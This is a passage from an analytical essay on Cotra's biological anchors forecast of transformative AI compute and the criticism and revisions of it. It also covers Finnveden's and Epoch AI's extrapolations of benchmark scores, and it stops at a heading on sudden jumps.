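Cotra derived the data requirement, KP^0.8, in Part 2 of her report. The constant K is easy to overlook, but a worked example in Part 3 sets it at 1,700. (The example's printed calculation uses 1e11 parameters, but its answer, 2e25 FLOP, follows from 3e9.) For a model with 3e14 parameters, P^0.8 is only 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 data points, or about two per parameter.

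Since nobody knows the right horizon for a transformative task, Cotra made three separate estimates.

| Horizon class | Range of H | Median H | Formula without K | Formula with K = 1,700 | Cotra's published median | OOMs over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e29 FLOP | 2e32 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP | +7.5 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 1e32 FLOP | 2e35 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP | +11.0 |
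| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e35 FLOP | 2e38 FLOP | 1e38 FLOP | +14.5 |

All the times are subjective. Cotra's text starts the long class at 8.8 hours, which is probably a mistake, because a median of one year and a width of three orders of magnitude require a start at about 12 days. Epoch AI's summary gives different medians for the short and long classes, 1e32 and 1e37 FLOP.

The formula falls two to three OOMs short of the published medians without K and overshoots them with K, by 1.3 OOMs for the short class and 0.3 for the long one. Some mismatch is expected, since Cotra combined whole probability distributions and not just their central values. But her medians rise by about 3.5 OOMs from class to class, which is odd because the median horizon rises by only 3 and no other term in the formula changes. Any difference of less than an OOM here is too small to read much into.

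The formula roughly reproduces GPT-3's training compute. With F = 1.75e12, a horizon of one token and K = 1,700, it gives 6e23 FLOP, about twice the true figure. This is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancel. The formula assigns a model of GPT-3's size 1.7 trillion tokens, when OpenAI used 300 billion, and it has no separate factor for the backward pass.

Errors in the brain estimate grow when they are converted to training compute. Cotra derives P from F, so if the brain does ten times as much computation, the model takes ten times as much compute to run and needs about 6 times as many data points. Training compute therefore grows as F^1.8, which turns Carlsmith's range of 4 OOMs into about 7 OOMs. Horizon length adds as many as 9 more OOMs, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

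### Tasks that mix short and long horizons

Real work involves skills with very different horizons. A novelist needs grammar, which a reader can judge within a sentence, and plot, which takes a whole book to judge. Using the formula requires averaging these horizons, and Cotra describes three ways to think about the average.

On one view, nearly all the difficulty lies in learning to predict what comes next. Learning this gives the model useful concepts, and the model then needs very little extra training to apply them to longer tasks, so the average horizon stays close to that of prediction.

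Another view is that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data has to consist of long experiences, such as spending months learning a complicated skill. Even a small share then dominates the average. If 1% of data points last a year and the rest last a second, the effective horizon is about three and a half days.

The last view is a compromise in which short skills transfer partly to longer ones, so the model needs fewer and fewer examples as the horizon grows. Suppose a fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, one second. A fraction q of the rest has a horizon of ten seconds, a fraction q of what then remains has a horizon of 100 seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q = 0.2 and 15 minutes if q = 0.8. By the formula, training compute differs by about 5 OOMs between the two cases.

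At q = 0.8, only one data point in about two million lasts 32 years, but those few contribute 512 of the 921 seconds in the 15-minute average. Raising q to 0.9 cuts the average to 9 seconds, because the number of examples then falls as fast as their length grows. Nobody could measure q well enough to choose between these values, so the compromise doesn't narrow the estimate much. Cotra at first leaned toward the view that long experiences dominate, but ended up very uncertain.

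### Does the model need to be as large as a brain?

One objection is that brains evolved under a limit on data that developers don't face. To get twice as much experience, an animal would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. A brain may therefore be much larger than it would need to be with more data. Developers can give a model thousands of lifetimes of text, so a smaller model might reach the same ability.

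A person has lived about 1e9 seconds by the age of 32, so a brain with 3e14 synapses has some 300,000 synapses for every second of experience. Someone who read nonstop for all that time would have seen only about 5 billion tokens. According to the corrected Chinchilla loss formula, a model with 3e14 parameters trained on that much text would predict text only about as well as a model with 1.6 billion parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2, trained on 35 billion tokens. People learn far more than that from far less text. The formula describes text models, not brains, so we can't use it to estimate how much smaller a model with ample training data could be.

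The objection would matter a lot if it were right. In Cotra's formula, a model with a tenth of the parameters that also takes a tenth of the computation to run needs 1.8 OOMs less training compute. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the smaller model would make up for its missing parameters by training on more data, which takes more compute.

One reply is that a small model with a huge amount of training may match a large one on tasks both have practised but still be slower to learn new ones, since larger models learn more from each token. Cotra thinks a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and brain size might be what matters for that.

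Because her method fixes the model's size in advance, the Chinchilla results raise its estimate, even though they let developers train a better model with the same compute. If data grows in proportion to parameters, as in those results, rather than as P^0.8, her model needs about 4 times as much data, extrapolating from GPT-3's size.

Comparing models with animals provides some check on the estimate. In Part 4 of her report, Cotra reasons that if the true requirement were ten orders of magnitude higher than she thought, 2020 models should have been far less capable than a fruit fly, and if it were ten orders of magnitude lower, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds. She judged that neither was true. This check can catch only enormous errors, and it depends on a rather subjective comparison between software and insects.

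The comparison has become harder to make since then. Cotra estimates that a mouse brain has about 1e12 synapses and runs at about 1e12 FLOP/s, so GPT-3 uses slightly more computation than a mouse. Kimi K2, with its 32 billion active parameters, does about 3e11 FLOP per subjective second, less than a third of the mouse's figure, yet it can write working software. A mouse can cross an unfamiliar room and find food, which robots still do badly. Either brains spend most of their computation on things that office work doesn't need, or FLOP per subjective second is a poor guide to ability across such different systems. Both explanations weaken the case that a model must run at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second to automate work on a computer, but they have less bearing on a model that would have to do everything a person can.

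### Does long work need long feedback?

Cotra's case for long horizons begins with how inefficiently neural networks learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, but DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. She estimated that GPT-3 processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading, yet it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. The standard training method had not become dramatically more efficient in decades, and she doubted that researchers would design a replacement that learns as fast as people do.

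A developer could instead train a model to become a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. The training program then has to compare models by how well they learn, which it can do only after each has had time to learn. Evolution presumably shaped human learning this way, over generations lasting months or years. Cotra took this as an initial reason to expect a horizon of similar length. She imagined populations of agents competing and cooperating in simulated worlds for subjective years at a time. These simulations would have to run much faster than real time. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year takes just under nine hours.

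She used the same argument to explain why nobody had yet built a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person. With a one-hour horizon and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, the formula gives the 2e25 FLOP mentioned above, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. Meta later used nearly twice that much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, though for predicting text.

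Cotra also listed many ways the horizon could be shorter than the task. A person who knows what good work looks like can reward each step without waiting for the final result, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model can imitate experts, or learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. It may also need only a few long examples if the long-term part of the skill is simple. In her example, an agent must learn both to control a complicated body and to choose which way to walk. If it gets a million one-second lessons in movement and ten 10,000-second lessons in direction, the average horizon is only 1.1 seconds. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's Dota 2 system, which beat strong human players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although games last around 20. It won mostly because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy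 didn't matter.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* goes further and argues that the horizon is too hard to measure for detailed forecasting. One could train many models on a task and fit a scaling law, but only a few organisations can do this carefully, and even OpenAI made mistakes in similar experiments. The alternative is to estimate the horizon from the length of a job's feedback loops, but this probably gives too high an answer. Someone learning to run a company, for example, gets much of their useful feedback from conversations and weekly figures, long before the company succeeds or fails. The paper's weak conclusion, that forecasters should keep a wide range of horizons and lean towards the shorter ones, is reasonable.

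Early evidence on how much compute pretraining can save was less encouraging. In 2021 Danny Hernandez and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far pretraining on ordinary text reduces the amount of Python code a model needs to see. If their formula also holds for a brain-sized model and a task with a horizon ten million times longer than that of pretraining, the plan that uses the least compute is to make the model about 1,200 times larger and pretrain it heavily. Training then takes around 600,000 times as much compute as a short-horizon run, compared with ten million times if every data point were long-horizon. That saves a little over one OOM. The extrapolation is extremely shaky, since there's no reason why moving from English to Python should resemble moving from English to running a research programme.

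### What the training of agents suggests

Since 2025 developers have tested something close to this at a modest scale. DeepSeek built its R1 model from DeepSeek-V3, which was already trained to predict text. It then gave the model mathematics and programming problems and rewarded it for correct final answers, with one reward per attempt. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 2,000 subjective seconds, which is just inside Cotra's medium class and 10,000 times the horizon of predicting one token. If every data point had to be that long, then by the formula training would take about 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining. By DeepSeek's own figures, this phase took about a twentieth as many chip-hours as pretraining.

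This is the best evidence so far for the view that models learn mostly through prediction. Developers of coding agents in 2025 and 2026 have followed the same order, training models first to predict trillions of tokens and then on tasks that automatic tests can grade. They also rely on two of the shortcuts from Cotra's list, human feedback and chains of short reasoning steps, both of which were in routine use by 2025. Cotra expected such techniques to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and thought they were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

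The evidence does not cover longer tasks. A computer can easily check answers in mathematics and code, but it may take a year to find out whether a research programme was worth starting. No developer has described training on episodes that last subjective months, so there is no direct test of whether a model needs them. For AI that automates programming or well-defined experiments, an estimate near the short-horizon end of the range now seems much more reasonable than 1e38 FLOP. A system that has to learn an unfamiliar profession on the job could still need feedback over long periods.

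Much recent discussion of agents uses "horizon" in a different sense from Cotra's. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the finished model completes at a stated success rate. A longer time horizon means a more capable model, whereas a longer effective horizon in Cotra's sense means that training for the task takes more compute. The two need not match, since a model that has learned mostly from one-token predictions can have a time horizon of several hours.

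Kwa warns in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than METR's 50% time horizon for an AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, and a more capable agent may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Doubling the time horizon therefore doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over.

The two ideas may still be connected. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* uses Cotra's definition to explain a difference between people and AI agents. People usually do better on a hard task when they get more time, whereas an agent's score levels off once the task is beyond its horizon. We would expect this if sustained work takes long practice. But the best models' time horizons have grown from minutes to hours since GPT-4, perhaps a hundredfold. If effective horizons had to grow by the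 same factor, Cotra's formula would require a hundred times as much training compute, even without a larger model.

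## Lifetime, genome and evolution: the other biological estimates and the combined distribution

Cotra's other three estimates each start from a different biological quantity: the computation a brain does while a person grows up, the information in the human genome, and the computation of every nervous system in our evolutionary history. She spent less time on these estimates and gave them a combined weight of only a quarter in her forecast, but they include her lowest and highest figures.

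### A human lifetime

Cotra assumes that an intelligent person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain does 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP in that time, only about three times GPT-3's training compute.

Cotra thought this was far too low and raised it by three orders of magnitude (OOMs), to 1e27 FLOP, or 3.5 OOMs more than GPT-3. She called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary, but had several reasons for making one. Existing models, including AlphaStar and GPT-3, needed much more experience than a person gets, yet weren't transformative. She estimates that OpenAI's Dota 2 system played for 200 human lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, language and physics that a model has to learn. Finally, AI researcher Paul Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts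 and found that ours typically cost 3 to 5 OOMs more to manufacture, but use only 1 to 3 OOMs more energy to run. Training a model is more like manufacturing it than running it.

Even the higher figure allows little training. A model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would reach 1e27 FLOP after 1e11 subjective seconds, about as much experience as GPT-3 had. By Cotra's own formula, a model of that size needs 6.5e14 data points, so the budget is too small by a factor of 6,500 even if each data point lasts only a second.

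Cotra saw two ways around this. One is that a much smaller model would be enough, running at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and learning from feedback within seconds. She doubted it, because the model would have to be at least a thousand times more efficient than the brain. Kimi K2 runs in that compute range, so although it is not transformative, the idea looks less far-fetched than it did in 2020. The other is that researchers find a way to train a large model on vastly less data than the trends imply, but she knew of no plausible way to do this within a few years.

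### The genome

The genome estimate uses the same training formula as the neural-network estimates, but with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra assumes 7.5e8 parameters, one per byte. The model still does 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. Its horizon runs from 1 to 32 years, with a midpoint of a little over 5 years (1.7e8 seconds), because Cotra assumes that training has to reproduce something evolution selected for over whole generations.

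With one data point per parameter, the calculation is

1e16 × 1.7e8 × 7.5e8 = 1.3e33 FLOP.

Cotra's published median is 3e33 FLOP, or +10 OOMs, which implies between two and three data points per parameter.

The idea is that evolution searched a space of genomes, each of which could grow into a large brain, and that this space is much smaller than the space of all possible brains. Researchers might manage something similar, but Cotra doubted that they could do it soon. A model built this way would do about 13 million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, compared with about 30 for her brain-sized network. If such designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them to save compute. Nobody knows whether the usual training methods could search such a space.

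She took a looser reading more seriously. On this reading, the network has the usual number of parameters and learns most things from short experiences, but the genome's size indicates how many of its training experiences must last for years.

We can test both readings with the mouse, whose genome is about the same size as ours. Suppose a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain could learn how to pick up new video games by training on one hour-long lesson per byte of genome. Training would take 1e11 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds × 7.5e8 lessons = 2.7e23 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3 used, and would have cost between $2 million and $3 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build fast learners of this kind, which Cotra counted as substantial evidence against the genome estimate.

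Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, objects that genome size is a poor guide to ability. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, and much of the human genome codes for things like the proteins in our kidneys. The objection is fair but has little effect on the estimate, which falls by about one order of magnitude if only a tenth of the genome matters for the brain.

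### Evolution

Cotra's highest estimate treats the whole of evolution as a training run. The first nervous systems probably appeared some 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 1e16 seconds. For the typical ancestor she uses a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 1e4 FLOP/s. With about 1e21 such animals alive at any time, all of them together do 1e25 FLOP/s, and the total is

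1e16 × 1e25 = 1e41 FLOP,

or +17.5 OOMs over GPT-3. It seems absurd to count every ancestor as a worm, but larger animals would hardly change the result. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each do 7e24 FLOP/s, a little less than the worms, and there have been that many people for only an instant of evolutionary time.

Researchers could probably do better than this. The size of an animal population depends on how much food and space there is, not on how many animals the search needs. Survival is also a very noisy sign of how good an animal's brain is. AlphaStar's training run used as much computation as evolution does in a hundredth of a second, yet AlphaStar was clearly more capable than the jellyfish-like creatures at the start of the process.

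Cotra left the median at 1e41 anyway, which she admitted was a fudge. She did this partly to make up for computation she had omitted, such as simulating the DNA of early animals. She also noticed that a lower median could fall below her long-horizon estimate, which would be odd because the evolution estimate is meant for a world in which training methods work worse than the long-horizon estimate assumes.

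In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected alternative figures that several people had proposed and added their own.

| Change to Cotra's calculation | Resulting figure |
|---|---|
| Add a modest simulated environment (at least 5e27 FLOP) | Still about 1e41 FLOP |
| Add a rich environment, simulated bodies and a search over brain designs | Higher, by an unknown amount |
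| Simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule | 1e60 FLOP |
| Convert the Earth's energy from the Sun into FLOP at the Landauer limit | 1e45 FLOP |
| Convert it at the efficiency of the human body instead | 2e40 FLOP |
| Allow for the possibility that our planet was lucky | Up to 1e47 FLOP |

The last row is an argument about observer selection. Anyone who can do this calculation lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligent beings, so a typical evolutionary search might take far more computation than ours did.

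Some of these figures measure different things. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution took from the computation people would need to imitate it. Only the imitation needs a simulated environment, and simulating Earth molecule by molecule would use vastly more compute than that requires.

Ahuja and Schmidt offer their own figure of 2e40 FLOP as an upper bound, but it isn't a firm one because it depends heavily on how much energy they count. A human body uses about 100 watts, so at 1e15 FLOP/s it does 1e13 FLOP per joule, and 2e40 FLOP takes 2e27 joules. About a million times that much energy reaches the Earth as sunlight in 1e16 seconds, so counting all of it would raise the figure by 6 OOMs.

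### From six estimates to one distribution

Before combining the estimates, Cotra lowered the probability she assigned to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Training AlphaStar had taken about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have trained it, or at least a model with a massive economic impact.

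She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP and did not reduce the probability of those above 1e27. Between these limits, the share of the original probability that she kept rose steadily with each OOM, from a quarter at 1e24 to half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution, raising its median to 1e28 FLOP, and about 10% in the short-horizon one. The other four distributions lost less than 5% each.

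The argument assumes that companies would have known what to train. It works well near 1e23 FLOP, where they had tried. Nobody had yet trained a model with 1e26 FLOP, so the lack of a transformative system at that scale was only weak evidence, and a partial reduction seems about right.

Cotra chose her weights partly by starting with the highest estimates. She thought there was a 90% chance that 1e41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon estimate or a lower one was right. This leaves 10% for the evolution estimate and 10% for requirements above it. She could see the case for putting 25% on requirements above the evolution estimate, but not 50%. She gave 35% to the three lowest estimates together and 30% to the medium-horizon estimate, which she favoured, leaving 15% for the long-horizon estimate.

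| Estimate | Median FLOP | OOMs over GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (before the reduction) | 1e27 | +3.5 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | +7.5 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | +10.0 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | +11.0 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | +14.5 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | +17.5 | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | no estimate | 10% |

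The weights put 35% below the medium-horizon estimate and 35% above it, so the combined median has to be close to 3e34 FLOP. A rough calculation that gives each of the six distributions a standard deviation of 3 OOMs puts the median at 1e35 FLOP (+11.5 OOMs), with half of the probability between about 6e31 and 1e39 FLOP (+8.3 to +15.5 OOMs). Changing the standard deviation to 2 or 4 OOMs hardly moves the median but does change the range.

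Raising the disputed evolution estimate from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP also has almost no effect on the median, because the estimate is already far above it. The change does make a very high requirement more likely, which matters to someone who wants to know whether transformative AI is possible this century.

Alexander raised the weight on the lifetime estimate to 20%, dropped the genome estimate, and gave the other four 20% each. On the same rough assumptions, this lowers the combined median by only half an OOM, to about 3e34 FLOP. He also changed the assumptions about spending, economic growth, chip prices and algorithms, and the median date moved from 2052 to about 2065.

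It bothered him that four of Cotra's six methods gave dates within twenty years of 2050 although their inputs differed widely. Exponential growth partly explains this, because it turns large differences in required compute into small differences in dates. In Alexander's account of the model, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two years after 2025, and better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Together these trends cover one OOM in about 2.6 years. An error of 3 OOMs in the requirement would therefore shift the date by only about eight years, as long as spending keeps growing.

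### Do biological quantities tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain does 1e13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and AI to match humans at about that time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI still did not match humans.

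Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first, but Yudkowsky writes that "we know almost nothing" about the last. He expects a skilled designer to need less computation than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do a vast amount of work in parallel, and a fast chip might need less computation to do the same work in sequence. The brain also uses around half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy. He takes this as a sign that evolution left much room for improvement in newer abilities such as general intelligence.

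He makes the same point with power consumption. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw that much, because a quantity that is essential to the brain can be useless for predicting what another design needs.

Karnofsky answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the estimates are meant to describe a brute-force method that might work, not the design that succeeds. Anyone with enough compute for that method could use it or any method that needs less, so its compute requirement is a soft upper bound on what transformative AI would need. He develops this argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the biological anchors method useful.

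Cotra makes the same argument in her report, but she treats the result as a central estimate because she expects obstacles other than compute, such as shortages of suitable data, to offset the chance of finding a method that needs less compute. Anyone who quotes her median as an upper bound is therefore claiming more than she did.

On power consumption, Karnofsky says he would take 20 watts seriously if AI got steadily better as it used more power and seemed about as capable as an insect when it used as much power as one. He thinks computation meets these conditions. The steady improvement is well documented, but the comparison with insects is as subjective as Cotra's own.

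The bound holds only if the brute-force method would work, which is the central disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that a GPT-style model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design probably could become transformative, and Cotra gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work even with less compute than the evolution estimate.

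Events since then support Karnofsky and Cotra on this point. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the assumptions that critics attacked have held up. Yudkowsky's guess was about the exact GPT design and training methods of the time, and developers have since changed both, so this evidence doesn't cleanly refute it. He was right that Cotra's dates were too late.

Nostalgebraist, a blogger who writes about language models, has a different objection, which is that the result depends mostly on a few weak inputs. The arithmetic supports this. The combined median is close to the medium-horizon estimate, which assumes a typical horizon of 8.8 hours. That figure is the midpoint of the middle range after Cotra divided the possible horizons into three equal parts, a division she describes as somewhat arbitrary. The other large input, the brain's FLOP/s, is uncertain by 4 OOMs. Detailed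 work on the remaining inputs can't make up for the weakness of these two.

Nostalgebraist's objection, the alternative evolution figures and Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-style models would stop improving all concern the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms. If Yudkowsky's guess were true, the requirement might be higher than all six estimates, or no amount of compute might be enough. But his prediction that researchers will find a better design is compatible with any 2020 requirement, because a better design in 2035 would reduce the FLOP needed in 2035, not the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms.

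Other criticisms, including arguments about chip prices, spending and regulation, affect only the date. Yudkowsky mentions Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away, and Cotra's median of 2050 fits it. The law would be a reason to distrust her date, but it has no bearing on whether 1e35 FLOP is too high. A lack of training data or simulated environments could also delay transformative AI after the compute becomes affordable.

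### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

The most important change was to the target. In 2020 she had in mind a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning researchers and engineers, because the resulting systems could then help build AI that does the rest. For example, if people would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI systems doing the research ten times faster would need one year.

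The narrower target lowers the compute requirement, and Cotra also thought AI research was unusually well suited to training with short horizons. There is a lot of code to learn from, and a program contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment.

The new target also weakened her main argument for long horizons, which was that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. She had come to think that the first transformative systems could manage without this ability if they were good enough at the programming they had trained on, though she had seen little evidence that models could acquire it without much compute.

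She therefore put significant weight on the new possibility that scaling a language model to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. Such a model's horizon would be about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her short-horizon class. By her formula, this reduces the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP to about 3e29, or +6 OOMs over GPT-3. She still expected developers to add reinforcement learning, but with so much less data that it would hardly change the total.

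Cotra's other revisions affected the estimated date of transformative AI but not the compute it would require. She found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this brings the date forward by two or three years at the pace in her original model. She also came to expect that profits from early AI products would pay for faster progress in chips and algorithms. However, companies had been slower to build useful products from language models than she expected, which pointed to a later date.

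The lower target helps only if researchers' time is the bottleneck in AI research. One reader objected that compute is often the bottleneck, even in small experiments, and that recent records on difficult benchmarks had come mostly from applying fairly simple techniques at enormous scale. If so, a model that automates the researchers would speed up AI progress by less than Cotra assumed, and transformative AI would require more compute than training that model.

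## Extrapolating benchmark scores upwards from GPT-3

The biological estimates make almost no use of GPT-3's test results. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), the researcher Lukas Finnveden fitted curves to the scores of GPT-3 and the seven smaller models that OpenAI trained with it, and used the curves to estimate how much compute a model would need to get nearly full marks.

### From eight models to a curve

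A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Brown and colleagues had run all eight models on dozens of benchmarks, including tests of translation, factual knowledge, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden used the scores the models got after a few worked examples in the prompt. He wouldn't have been very impressed by a high score on any one benchmark, because models often get high scores through statistical quirks in the questions. He would have been more impressed by a single model that did well on nearly all of them from so few examples.

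Plotting the scores against model size would have been misleading, because OpenAI trained every model on 300 billion tokens. That was more than the small models needed and, by the scaling laws of the time, barely enough for the largest. The small models therefore scored higher than they would have with an amount of data suited to their size, so the plot would have understated the benefit of extra size. Finnveden corrected for this in four steps.

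1. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0% and the best achievable score as 100%. Where Brown and colleagues gave a human score, he put the best achievable score about 5% above it. He then averaged the scores within each of 11 categories and gave every category equal weight, so that the ten arithmetic tests wouldn't dominate.
2. He plotted the results against the logarithm of each model's loss on text it had not seen in training.
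3. He fitted straight lines and sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves. His sigmoids rise from 0% to 100% and are steepest at 50%.
4. He converted loss into compute with Kaplan's rule against overfitting, under which data grows as N^0.74, and assumed a single pass through the data. By this rule, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%.

Most categories improved at similar rates, and their trends looked fairly straight on the graph. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%. He used the sigmoids as his median guess, though he thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

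### What nearly full marks would cost

Finnveden concluded that close-to-optimal benchmark scores would take at least about 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute than GPT-3. He thought developers would more likely than not reach them with 5 to 6 OOMs more, or about 3e28 to 3e29 FLOP. At his price of 2.4e17 FLOP per dollar, GPT-3's training run would cost $1.3 million, a run 3 OOMs larger about $1 billion, and one 5 to 6 OOMs larger between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

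He then took about one OOM off the central estimate for better software, after allowing for possible trouble finding data, which left a cost of $10 billion to $100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years would reduce this to $1 billion to $10 billion. Only the estimate of 5 to 6 OOMs is for compute with 2020 methods, so it is the one to compare with Cotra's.

Finding enough training data was a worry. By his scaling law, a model at +5 to +6 OOMs needs roughly 40 to 110 trillion tokens, but he counted only a little over 1 trillion in Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text. He thought developers could find at least ten times that much in sources such as books, video or private email if there was enough money in it.

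Under the same law, such a model would have between 130 and 500 trillion parameters. Cotra's median, 300 trillion, is in that range, and Finnveden took this as some evidence that her median was roughly right. The evidence is weak, because the 80% range in her model ran from 0.3 trillion to 1 million trillion parameters, so almost any answer would have fallen inside it.

### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

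Finnveden first checked his curves in 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* adds the model's scores to his old graph without refitting the sigmoids. PaLM's average score was right on the curve. It beat the trend on SuperGLUE, a mixed set of language tests, matched it on common sense and reading, and fell below it on factual questions, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to.

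This was a modest test because PaLM used less than one OOM more compute than GPT-3. Finnveden also noted that Google claimed to have improved its methods in the two years since GPT-3. If so, a model that only matched the trend arguably did worse than expected.

The Chinchilla paper came out at about the same time, with a new scaling law that undermined his x-axis. The law lowered the compute needed to reach a given score, but it raised estimates like Cotra's, which fix the model's size in advance. When Finnveden put the Chinchilla figures into his replica of Cotra's model, the median compute requirement across her neural-network estimates rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, mostly because the replica had assumed far less data.

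One reader estimated from the published graphs that the new law would cut the compute needed for a given score by two orders of magnitude. Finnveden didn't accept this. His forecast already assumed that data would have to grow faster than in Kaplan's compute-optimal rule, so the new law would save less compute. The two papers had also measured loss on different text, divided into different tokens, so he couldn't compare their losses directly.

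In 2023 he worked around the second problem. For each GPT-3 model, he calculated the smallest number of parameters and tokens that would reach its loss under Kaplan's law, then put those numbers into the Chinchilla formula. With reducible loss on the x-axis, the curves predicted faster progress even before he added any new models.

Then he added two.

- Google had not published PaLM-2's size. A press leak gave 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.3e24 FLOP, and Finnveden thought anything from about 4e24 to 1.4e25 was plausible. The average trend passed between the results for those two limits.
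- For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2e25 FLOP, or +1.8 OOMs over GPT-3. OpenAI had published scores on only four of his more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, matched it on one test and fell short on two. The average was again on the curve, though he had expected better algorithms and fine-tuning to put it above.

From the updated curves, Finnveden estimated that the average score would reach 90% with about one more OOM of compute and 95% with about three. If he was counting from GPT-4, 95% would take about 2e28 FLOP, which is 4.8 OOMs more than GPT-3 and slightly less than his original central estimate.

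### Epoch AI's back-tests

Epoch AI tested this kind of forecast more systematically in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The paper covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five OOMs of compute, and two newer benchmarks. BIG-Bench is a large collection of varied tasks, and MMLU is the set of exam-style questions on which Chinchilla had beaten Gopher. For each back-test, Epoch AI hid the strongest models' results, fitted a curve to the rest, and compared the curve's predictions with the hidden scores.

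Sigmoid extrapolations of a benchmark's overall score were off by 6 percentage points on average when predicting up to one OOM ahead. The error grew with distance, and the method required data from models that had already made some progress on the benchmark. Individual tasks were harder to predict, with errors below 10% for over half of them but much larger for a few. This supports Finnveden's choice to average over many tests, but his central estimate requires extrapolating five or six OOMs.

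Epoch AI also expected models to pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench at around 6e25 FLOP (+2.3 OOMs over GPT-3), and gave about a 90% chance of this by 5e26 FLOP (+3.2 OOMs). Later results suggest that this forecast was, if anything, cautious. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) used thousands of mostly open-weight models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 1e24 FLOP, a sixtieth of Epoch AI's central figure, that score was 70% on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-Bench's harder tasks. These models had further training after pretraining, which helps explain the difference.

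### Sudden jumps

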